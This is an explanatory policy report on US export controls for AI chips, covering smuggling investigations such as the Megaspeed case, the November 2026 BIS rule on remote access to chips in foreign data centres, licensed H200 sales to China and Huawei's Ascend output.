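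There is strong evidence that AI chips are smuggled into China, but not of how many. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert American-assembled AI servers to China (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By November the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations, over chips allegedly worth billions of dollars. Charges alone don't prove smuggling, but even Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now accepts that smugglers are getting its chips into China.

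Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell smuggling from renting. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company had split from a Chinese gaming business in 2023 and bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. US investigators suspect it sent some of the chips to China. If the chips stayed in Malaysia, Megaspeed could lawfully rent them to Alibaba. An inspector could count the chips but would also have to trace any that were missing. Megaspeed's ownership matters too, because sellers would have needed a licence if its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

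In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) confirmed the outline of the investigation, saying that Commerce opened it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

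The reason the case moved is disputed. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel emailed the BIS agents and said that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had allowed Nvidia to contact them, according to a New York Times report described in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agents refused a meeting. A Commerce official told the Times that Kessler had instructed them to handle the case strictly by the book. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. These events are consistent both with improper influence and with prosecutors trying to protect their case.

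Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in November 2026 that Alice Huang had left on 30 August 2025, that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate, and that the press reports were "not supported by verifiable evidence" (Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026)).

No charges or court filings against Megaspeed were public by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Singapore had asked the United States for help in September 2025 and said it received little. In mid-November, Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements, as 黃 (2026) reported in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not banning chip exports to the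 company (CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him*). Nvidia's "no sell" decision stopped its own sales to Megaspeed but did not affect the chips Megaspeed already had, and Alibaba was reportedly still using some of them in August 2026.

Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips they cannot readily import by renting them in data centers abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training models in Southeast Asia. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia, where their company had rented servers containing Nvidia chips. US export controls have mainly restricted the shipment of chips rather than remote access to them, which has left room for such arrangements.

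Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. Nvidia said that information from senior US officials had left the board confident that his return posed no national security risk. Its independent directors are still investigating, and the company has created a board committee on export controls and begun looking for a chief compliance officer.

On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

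The scandal quickly affected Chinese developers unconnected to Megaspeed. By 12 November, Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve Nvidia chips abroad because they feared new restrictions on remote use, according to three unnamed people cited in *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. One large Chinese cloud company had discussed reserving capacity abroad, and smaller developers were considering doing the same in Southeast Asia (Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026)). BIS released its new rule within the week.

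## The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips

Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), still regulates only where chips go and what their owners use them for, and does not define renting out a chip as an export. This helps to explain why it covers a data centre in Malaysia but not one in Virginia.

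The rule also added a separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export-control law for the power to do this, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule.

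### Which shipments need a licence

The restriction on data centres, in section 744.24 of the EAR, is an end-use control, so it depends on how the chips will be used. It applies if a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS already applied this headquarters rule to sales, and now a rental can require a licence too.

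The rule can apply to a data centre anywhere outside the United States. BIS already required licences for sales to data centres in countries under US arms embargoes, although Johnson describes the new rule as restricting those sales. The new control matters most in places such as Osaka or Norway, where a seller ordinarily needs no licence for advanced chips.

BIS's control also covers indirect access, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a Singaporean reseller. A start-up that moved its headquarters from Shanghai to Singapore would be a harder case, because BIS tells data centres to look for any Chinese ownership or control, but the licence requirement depends on where the company is headquartered.

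A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use when it ships the chips. As elsewhere in the EAR, being aware that the use is highly probable counts as knowledge, and BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a company ignored the facts or avoided learning them. A server maker that sells 5,000 chips to an operator whose only known customer is ByteDance can't protect itself by not asking who will use them. But a seller that made reasonable enquiries and found nothing has not broken the rule if a Chinese tenant arrives a year later, and the operator is then responsible for the licence.

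Suppliers also can't avoid the control by building the chips into foreign products. The EAR normally exempt a foreign-made product if controlled US parts make up only a small share of its value, usually up to 25%. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), that exemption does not apply here, so the control still covers a US chip after a Taiwanese company has put it in a server.

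BIS will review applications for remote access case by case, but it would probably refuse a Chinese subsidiary that tried to buy the same chips. BIS has therefore given itself more discretion to approve a rental than a sale, although it calls the new control a "logical extension" of the old ones.

The control does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as the programs that choose videos for a social media feed or products for an online shop. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance could benefit greatly, because TikTok depends on such a system and needs computers near its users. But a tenant could use the same chips to rank videos during the day and train a chatbot at night. An operator can measure a tenant's electricity use and network traffic but usually can't see what the tenant's programs do, so it would probably have to rely on the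 tenant's written assurances, perhaps with a right to audit them.

### How much is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold comes to:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758 \text{ H100s}$$

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. A B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell series, has a TPP of about 36,000, so the threshold is about 333 chips. A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so the threshold is 200 chips. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so a tenant is below the threshold with two full racks and above it with three. Three racks need well under 1 megawatt of power.

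The new threshold, equivalent to 758 H100s, is very low by the standards of frontier training. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for a frontier model. The new threshold is also less than half of what that rule would have let a single company in a capped country import each year without a licence.

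But 758 H100s can still train a useful model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which 758 H100s could perform in about four months. They could also serve a large model to many users. BIS says it wants to prevent advanced models from being trained or run, so the rule affects even a Chinese developer that rents chips in Europe only to answer users' requests.

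Of the foreign leases to Chinese companies, every one whose size is public is far above the threshold. The smallest of these, ByteDance's in Norway, involved more than 2,000 B200s, or at least 72 million TPP. ByteDance or its provider would therefore need a licence or the recommender exception to continue the lease at that size.

TPP measures the chips' maximum speed rather than the total computing done, so a tenant that rents 1,000 H100s for one weekend is above the threshold, while one that uses 700 for three years is below it despite doing far more computing. The advantage is that an operator can calculate TPP from the contract before the rental begins.

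### Linked sites and existing tenants

BIS adds up the computing power in linked data centres to stop operators from avoiding the threshold by splitting a Chinese tenant's chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Many cloud companies run their sites this way because it lets them move work away from a building that is full or has lost power.

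The control also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has. Suppose a Japanese company imports 2,000 B200s for local customers and leases half of them to Tencent a year later. The new use counts as an in-country transfer even though no chip has moved, so the company needs a licence. This is true even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

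Under a different provision, data centres that were already renting this much computing power to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they will "face future export restrictions". BIS may have chosen this threat because continuing an existing rental involves no new shipment or change of use, which makes it harder to call a violation. The threat could still be effective against an operator that expects to buy the next generation of chips. Some shipments that were already on their way also have a conditional 30-day exemption.

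### Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to these five countries even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. BIS says the countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sent there are more likely to end up somewhere they are not allowed. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

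The requirement does not apply to chips going to companies headquartered in the United States or to their subsidiaries. In return, BIS wants monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster specifies that the exporter has to file them. The exporter would be Nvidia or a server maker in some cases, and the cloud company itself if it ships its own servers.

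Neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's account applies this exclusion to the end-use control. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore import chips for its ordinary customers without a licence, but like any other company, it needs a licence if it will provide more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company.

BIS also tightened the rules for factories anywhere that make advanced chips for designers in these countries or in other countries that face a licence requirement. Since January 2025, factories and packaging companies have had to presume that certain sophisticated chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order its own AI chips from a foreign factory through a front company. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption if the chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent company,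 is in one of those countries. A Singaporean firm that designs chips for cars or phones might now have to prove more about its products before a factory will ship them.

### A Malaysian operator with one Chinese tenant

A hypothetical Malaysian company owns two data centres, one in Johor and one near Kuala Lumpur, with 2,000 H100s in each. Since the summer of 2026 it has rented 500 chips at each site to a Singaporean company, which uses them to train and run a chatbot. The Malaysian company's software treats the two sites as one pool and moves work between them.

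The operator first has to find out who the tenant is. The contract names a Singaporean company, so the operator needs ownership records up to the ultimate parent, which in this case has its headquarters in Shanghai. A local registration document isn't enough, as Alibaba's use of a shell company to rent chips in Malaysia shows. The operator also has to ask whether the tenant resells its computing power, and to whom.

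The operator then counts the chips:

$$500 \times 15{,}832 \approx 7.9 \text{ million TPP at each site}$$

Each site alone is below the threshold, but because the sites are linked, the operator must count their combined total of 15.8 million. The recommender exception doesn't apply because the tenant runs a chatbot.

The simplest solution is to take 243 chips away from the tenant, leaving it with 757 H100s and slightly less than 12 million TPP. One more chip would put it over the limit. The operator could instead stop running the two sites as one pool, so that the tenant has 500 chips in each of two separate data centres. This would probably make both sites less efficient, since neither could use the other's idle chips. It might also fail if the tenant connected the two sites itself and the operator knew.

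To keep the arrangement as it is, the operator has to obtain a licence by 17 February. Applying by then might not be enough, because BIS refers to obtaining the licence within the 90 days. An operator that applies in January therefore needs a plan in case it has to reduce the service while it waits.

A tenant above the threshold can also affect the operator's other customers. BIS describes the control as covering chips destined for a data centre that provides this kind of access, not only those the Chinese company will use. If the operator orders another 500 H100s for a Malaysian bank, those chips may also need an end-use licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The Malaysian operator could put its tenant's chips on a separate network in one building and expand elsewhere.

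The 500 chips for the bank need a licence in any case, because they are going to a Malaysian company in Malaysia. The exporter would normally apply for it, but will ask the operator about its customers and may refuse to ship if the answers are vague.

The EAR generally require companies to keep their export records for five years. The operator should keep the ownership documents, the contracts, a dated count of the chips available to each tenant, and evidence of how its sites are connected. The dated count matters because the operator could exceed the threshold by accident. If a tenant with 700 H100s requests 100 more and the system supplies them automatically, the operator may have made an unlicensed transfer before its legal department knows about the request. A sensible operator would set a software limit somewhat below the threshold of 12 million TPP.

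BIS refers to access for "an entity" in one part of the document and for "companies" in another, so two unrelated Chinese tenants with 500 H100s each might count separately or together toward the threshold. A cautious operator would add them up. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how computing power is added up to be important subjects for comments.

These tasks are not especially difficult for a large cloud company with a compliance department, but they are more of a burden for a local operator with a few customers and perhaps one lawyer. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) had already reported in August that limits on remote use could increase compliance requirements for operators in Southeast Asia.

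### The American provider next door

An American hyperscaler with a data centre in Johor could import 10,000 GB300s without a licence as long as the exporter files the monthly reports. But to lease 1,000 H100s to the same Chinese tenant, it would need the same licence as its Malaysian neighbour. The table shows how the two requirements combine.

| Data centre | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the customers? |
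|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator in Johor, no Chinese tenants | Yes | No |
| Malaysian operator in Johor, Chinese tenant above 12 million TPP | Yes | Yes |
| US hyperscaler in Johor, no Chinese tenants | No, but monthly reports | No |
| US hyperscaler in Johor, Chinese tenant above 12 million TPP | No, but monthly reports | Yes |
| Japanese operator in Osaka, Chinese tenant above 12 million TPP | No | Yes |
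| US hyperscaler in Virginia, any tenant | No | No |

The American company has a clear advantage in competing for non-Chinese customers. A US developer that wants 5,000 GB300s in Malaysia by the summer would probably prefer a provider that can order them immediately to one that first needs a licence, even if the second is cheaper. A Japanese or British cloud company building in Malaysia faces the same disadvantage, because only US-headquartered companies benefit from the exclusion. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a US provider keep at most 7% of its computing power in Malaysia, but the new rule sets no such limit.

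Local operators may also lose more of their existing business than the hyperscalers. Chinese companies are among the biggest customers of independent data centres in Southeast Asia, while the hyperscalers have many other customers. An operator that drops a Chinese tenant to avoid the end-use control can rent its existing chips to another customer, but it needs a licence to buy newer ones for that customer.

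The hyperscaler can also offer the Chinese tenant space in Virginia, which the Malaysian operator can't. Network delay would make Virginia less attractive for serving users in Asia, but it matters little for training.

Local companies still have land, buildings and grid connections that the hyperscalers want. Since the exclusion depends on who receives or uses the chips, a Malaysian company could rent its building to an American cloud company that brings its own chips. That would be safer, but less profitable if most of the profit comes from renting out chips. The rule leaves US developers with fewer practical choices of cloud in these five countries.

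### Chinese companies can still rent chips in the United States

The end-use control applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. When Nvidia delivers chips to a data centre in Ohio, it does none of these, so the rule does not require the cloud company there to get a licence before renting 50,000 of them to ByteDance.

About 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres in the United States, according to a Center for Technology and Statecraft report described in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026). The Center estimates that ByteDance accounts for most of this and would be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. At 60,000 TPP each, those chips would total 300 times the threshold that would apply in Malaysia.

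If 60,000 chips are most of the 13%, Chinese companies would be remotely using the equivalent of at least 460,000 chips worldwide. But the Center's estimate for ByteDance alone ranges from 10,000 to 200,000, so the total could be much lower or higher. Some of the American capacity may not support Chinese AI development, since ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business.

Chinese companies may have preferred other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in May. That is also the best argument for continuing to let them use data centres in the United States. If the US government wants to know what Chinese developers are training, it might prefer that they train in Virginia, where it can go to court for the provider's records, rather than in Jakarta. That benefit depends on officials actually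 checking, and the rule doesn't require American data centres to report their Chinese tenants.

### Earlier attempts to control rented computing

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on emergency economic powers instead of export law, so it could cover rentals even though they aren't exports. Unlike the November rule, it would have covered ByteDance renting chips in Virginia. It would not have covered a rental from an Indonesian operator with its own chips, which the November rule does cover.

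Commerce had not finished that rule when the administration changed in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the order behind its AI reporting requirement. He had signed the order behind the identity checks himself, in the last days of his first term.

In Congress, Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, took a more direct approach with the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let BIS control remote access as well as exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, wherever the chips were, without having to find a shipment or a change of use. The House passed a version in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. Lawler reintroduced the bill in 2025 and told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the export rules, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect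 access* (2026). The House has passed this version too, but it is not yet law.

Because of the November rule, lawmakers can no longer argue for the bill by saying that foreign rentals are uncontrolled. But the rule strengthens the argument that the bill is needed for rentals in American data centres, which are now the obvious gap and which BIS would have difficulty controlling under its existing approach. The bill would also make it harder for a cloud company to argue that BIS has stretched the meaning of a transfer.

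Other Senate proposals focus more on the chips themselves than on renting access to them. One would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, and another would ask Commerce to track chips to detect diversion. A third would press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match US restrictions on supplying Chinese chip makers. Tracking could help enforce the November rule by showing that a chip is still in Johor, but it would not reveal who is using the chip.

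In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already begun requiring applicants for licences to send certain chips to China to list remote users headquartered in China and similar countries. That gave BIS some information about new sales, but none about the thousands of chips that operators had already bought without a licence.

### Treasury, the White House and a rule BIS says it did not write

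The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule, but the Treasury Department wrote and directed it together with the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

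The announcement came during a public dispute in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for acting too slowly against Megaspeed. Four days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that Commerce was completing the rule and could use it to answer such criticism. Both accounts may be partly true, since several agencies usually work on a rule like this. The announcement's wording could reflect an attempt by Treasury to claim credit or by Commerce to avoid blame.

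BIS has to administer the rule, even though it has publicly attributed the text to someone else. Its officials will decide which sites are linked, what counts as a recommender system and which Chinese tenants get a licence. Companies will need clear answers from them before February.

The rule has also reopened an argument about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions on this point "significant but contestable". A data-centre operator could point to BIS's own cloud opinions of 2009 and 2014. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, reads these to mean that US export controls did not bar such access before November. BIS had also said in May 2026 that genuine operators did not have to stop using the chips they had.

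A good deal of money depends on whether an operator's earlier rentals were lawful. If they were, the operator only has to get a licence or reduce the service by February. If some were not, it may have to consider disclosing its own violations, and an investor or lender may ask what penalties it could face. The strongest case against an operator would probably rest on other facts, such as that it bought chips on behalf of a Chinese company and called the arrangement a rental.

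### Will the rule slow Chinese developers?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. He also called remote access "a feature of the last policy", according to Rogelberg. The first statement is close to the argument for the new rule, because if renting chips is as good as owning them, controlling only sales achieves little. The second reflects Nvidia's commercial interest in selling to foreign clouds. Renting does differ from owning, however, because a provider can cut off a tenant but not an owner. This matters if relations worsen during a training run, but not once the tenant has downloaded the finished model.

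The rule should hurt Chinese developers if they lack good alternatives to American chips. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft report, told Rogelberg that these chips are "still the best thing they can get their hands on". But the rule doesn't cut off Chinese developers' access to American chips entirely.

A Chinese developer could stay below the threshold by renting 757 H100s from each of twenty unconnected operators, for a total of about 15,000 without a licence. These chips would be a poor substitute for one large cluster, since a training run needs fast links between chips. But they could serve users or generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning, and each operator would know only about its own share. If the developer joined the sites together for training, BIS might count them as linked, but it would first have to discover the connection. The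 end-use control therefore gives Chinese developers a direct legal reason to use more clouds, especially small ones.

Pilz expects smugglers to adapt as well, by moving from Southeast Asia to Japan, Taiwan and Europe, because shipments to Malaysia and its neighbours now attract more scrutiny. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. Using these measures against Japan or Germany would be a serious step, and smugglers may count on BIS being reluctant to take it.

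In early December, about two weeks after the rule took effect, the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that Chinese hyperscalers' leasing of foreign data centres would double between 2026 and 2029. The forecast could be right despite the rule if BIS grants many licences, or if much of the leased space is for recommender systems, ordinary cloud services or Chinese-made chips.

The biggest uncertainty is how many licenses BIS will grant. Because it reviews applications case by case, BIS could refuse or approve nearly every one without changing the rule, and its decision may depend on trade talks. BIS released the rule on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*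 (2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares two approaches to China, a transactional one and strict enforcement of the controls on chips and computing power, and considers a path between them more likely.

By early December there was no public record of a Chinese tenant losing access to chips because of the rule, or of BIS granting or refusing a licence under it. Existing tenants have until February, and most have good reason to keep training until then.

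## Licensed H200 sales and Chinese-made chips: computing inside China

In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, which it would previously have refused by default. US officials had approved 879,000 chips for China by the end of May, but only a small share had reached the mainland by November, and the Chinese government was blocking most of the rest. For computing inside China, Chinese developers therefore still rely on older Nvidia chips and on Chinese-made chips, which are slower and in short supply.

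### What the January rule allows

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow H200 sales to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its license review policy five weeks later, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a new Nvidia chip designed to fit just under the limits wouldn't qualify.

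BIS probably added the bandwidth limit because TPP leaves out memory speed, which matters a lot for serving models. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, but reads its memory about 40% faster, at 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

An exporter must certify that a Chinese order will not delay US customers' orders for its advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise supply US users. Nvidia would find this hard to certify for newly made H200s during a shortage, because TSMC makes them with a process closely related to the one it uses for Blackwell chips. It would be easier to certify for H200s already in stock.

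The rule also caps the total TPP of each chip model sent to China and Macau at half the total shipped to US customers since that model's launch. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to US customers, it could send 500,000 to China. The H200's cap will hardly grow if US customers keep moving to newer chips.

Every shipment must have a sample tested in the United States by an independent American laboratory. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must pass through the United States on the way to China. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to chips that go to China from any other country.

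This detour lets the US government charge for the sales. The rule itself requires no payment, but the day before it took effect the White House imposed a 25% tariff on imported chips with the same performance, exempting those for US data centres and most other domestic uses. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the president tied the tariff to his earlier plan to take 25% of the revenue from H200 sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government charges for the chips when they enter the country rather than when they leave.

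Chinese buyers must also check their cloud customers to keep military users and blacklisted companies from using the chips remotely. The exporter has to send BIS a description of these checks and a list of the buyer's intended cloud customers located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. For Tencent, which runs one of China's largest clouds, that list could be very long and out of date within days. BIS would have difficulty verifying the list because US officials can inspect sites in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation.

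A buyer that rents out licensed H200s must promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on them to anyone the licence application did not name, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes the weights of many of its models. Read literally, this licence condition would stop it from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on licensed H200s, and the rule has no explicit exception for published weights.

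BIS expected the change to produce 100 more applications a year and a total of 28.3 extra hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application, which can only be the time it takes to fill in the form. Morgan Lewis advised exporters to track their US sales of each model, coordinate production plans with their factories, investigate their customers' customers and allow extra time for the laboratory.

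The new policy applies only to users in China and Macau. Alibaba can apply to bring H200s to Hangzhou, but its Singapore subsidiary still faces a presumption of denial for the same chips. This gives Chinese companies a reason to train in China after earlier controls encouraged them to train abroad.

### Approved in Washington, held up in Hong Kong

Export licences are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 export-control law to publish the applications for exports to China. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the applications include requests by Nvidia to sell through companies that the committee considers possible fronts for smuggling.

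| Stage | Chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to ship | More than 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| US approved | 879,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| In storage in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | November 2026 |
| Beijing might let in | Possibly fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 |
| Reached several large internet companies | About 10,000 each | By November 2026 |

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. The Pentagon lists all four as companies linked to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, said it was "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies. The four companies account for 31% of the chips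 approved, but most of the approved chips had not arrived.

In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "very few shipments", according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) by FDD, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) likewise found that deliveries remained negligible, although the number of licensed buyers was growing. FDD argued that even limited sales were a serious risk.

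The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve every purchase and wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. An Nvidia server with eight H200s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would need roughly 765 megawatts, not counting cooling.

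Chinese officials also told companies in July that Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese chips for serving users, according to a report by The Information described in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). This would give developers American chips for training, the work that Chinese chips do worst, and leave the serving market to Chinese chip makers.

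Nvidia's accounts also suggest that most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong were still unsold. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips, while 600,000 would have brought in about $16 billion. The licensed Chinese sales were about 2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data centres worldwide that quarter.

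On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, did not explain why. Beijing's import limits are an obvious reason, but Nvidia was also under political attack in the United States. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

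Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Some buyers had turned to intermediaries and indirect routes. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export rules, for over $35 billion. If each card scored just under the main limit of 4,800 TPP, the order would roughly equal 900,000 H200s in total TPP. But graphics cards usually have much slower links to each other, so the companies probably want them for serving models.

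### Huawei's chips and the memory they need

Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, designs China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series. Its main Chinese competitor is Cambricon, and Alibaba and Baidu also design their own chips. The table compares two Ascend chips with American ones, using the makers' published speeds.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
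| Nvidia GB300 | About 60,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 12,000 | 3,200 | Made in China |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | About 8,000 | 4,000 | Made in China |

The 910C has about three-quarters of the H200's TPP and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth. The newer 950DT has a lower TPP than the 910C, but it reads memory faster and supports 8-bit floating-point numbers, which many recent models rely on.

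Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips, while Nvidia's comparable rack links 72 Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's system did about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's but used nearly four times as much electricity. China can build power stations quickly, so it may be able to supply the electricity more easily than the extra chips.

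Huawei's output of Ascend chips is uncertain. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while SemiAnalysis put the figure at roughly 800,000. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend series. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a 910C contains two, so the same output looks much larger when counted in dies than in chips. Huawei had also reportedly stockpiled dies that TSMC made for an intermediary, which let it finish more chips than it could have with Chinese-made dies alone.

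If Huawei met its plan for the 910C, those chips would have a total TPP of:

$$600{,}000 \times 12{,}000 = 7.2 \text{ billion}$$

If the 879,000 chips that Washington approved in six months were all H200s, their combined total processing performance (TPP) would be about 13.9 billion. By blocking most of them, Beijing has given up more computing power than Huawei planned to produce with its main chip in a year.

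Memory may limit Huawei's production more than processor dies do. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. BIS restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own version from a source it did not name. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 600,000 chips need 4.8 million stacks.

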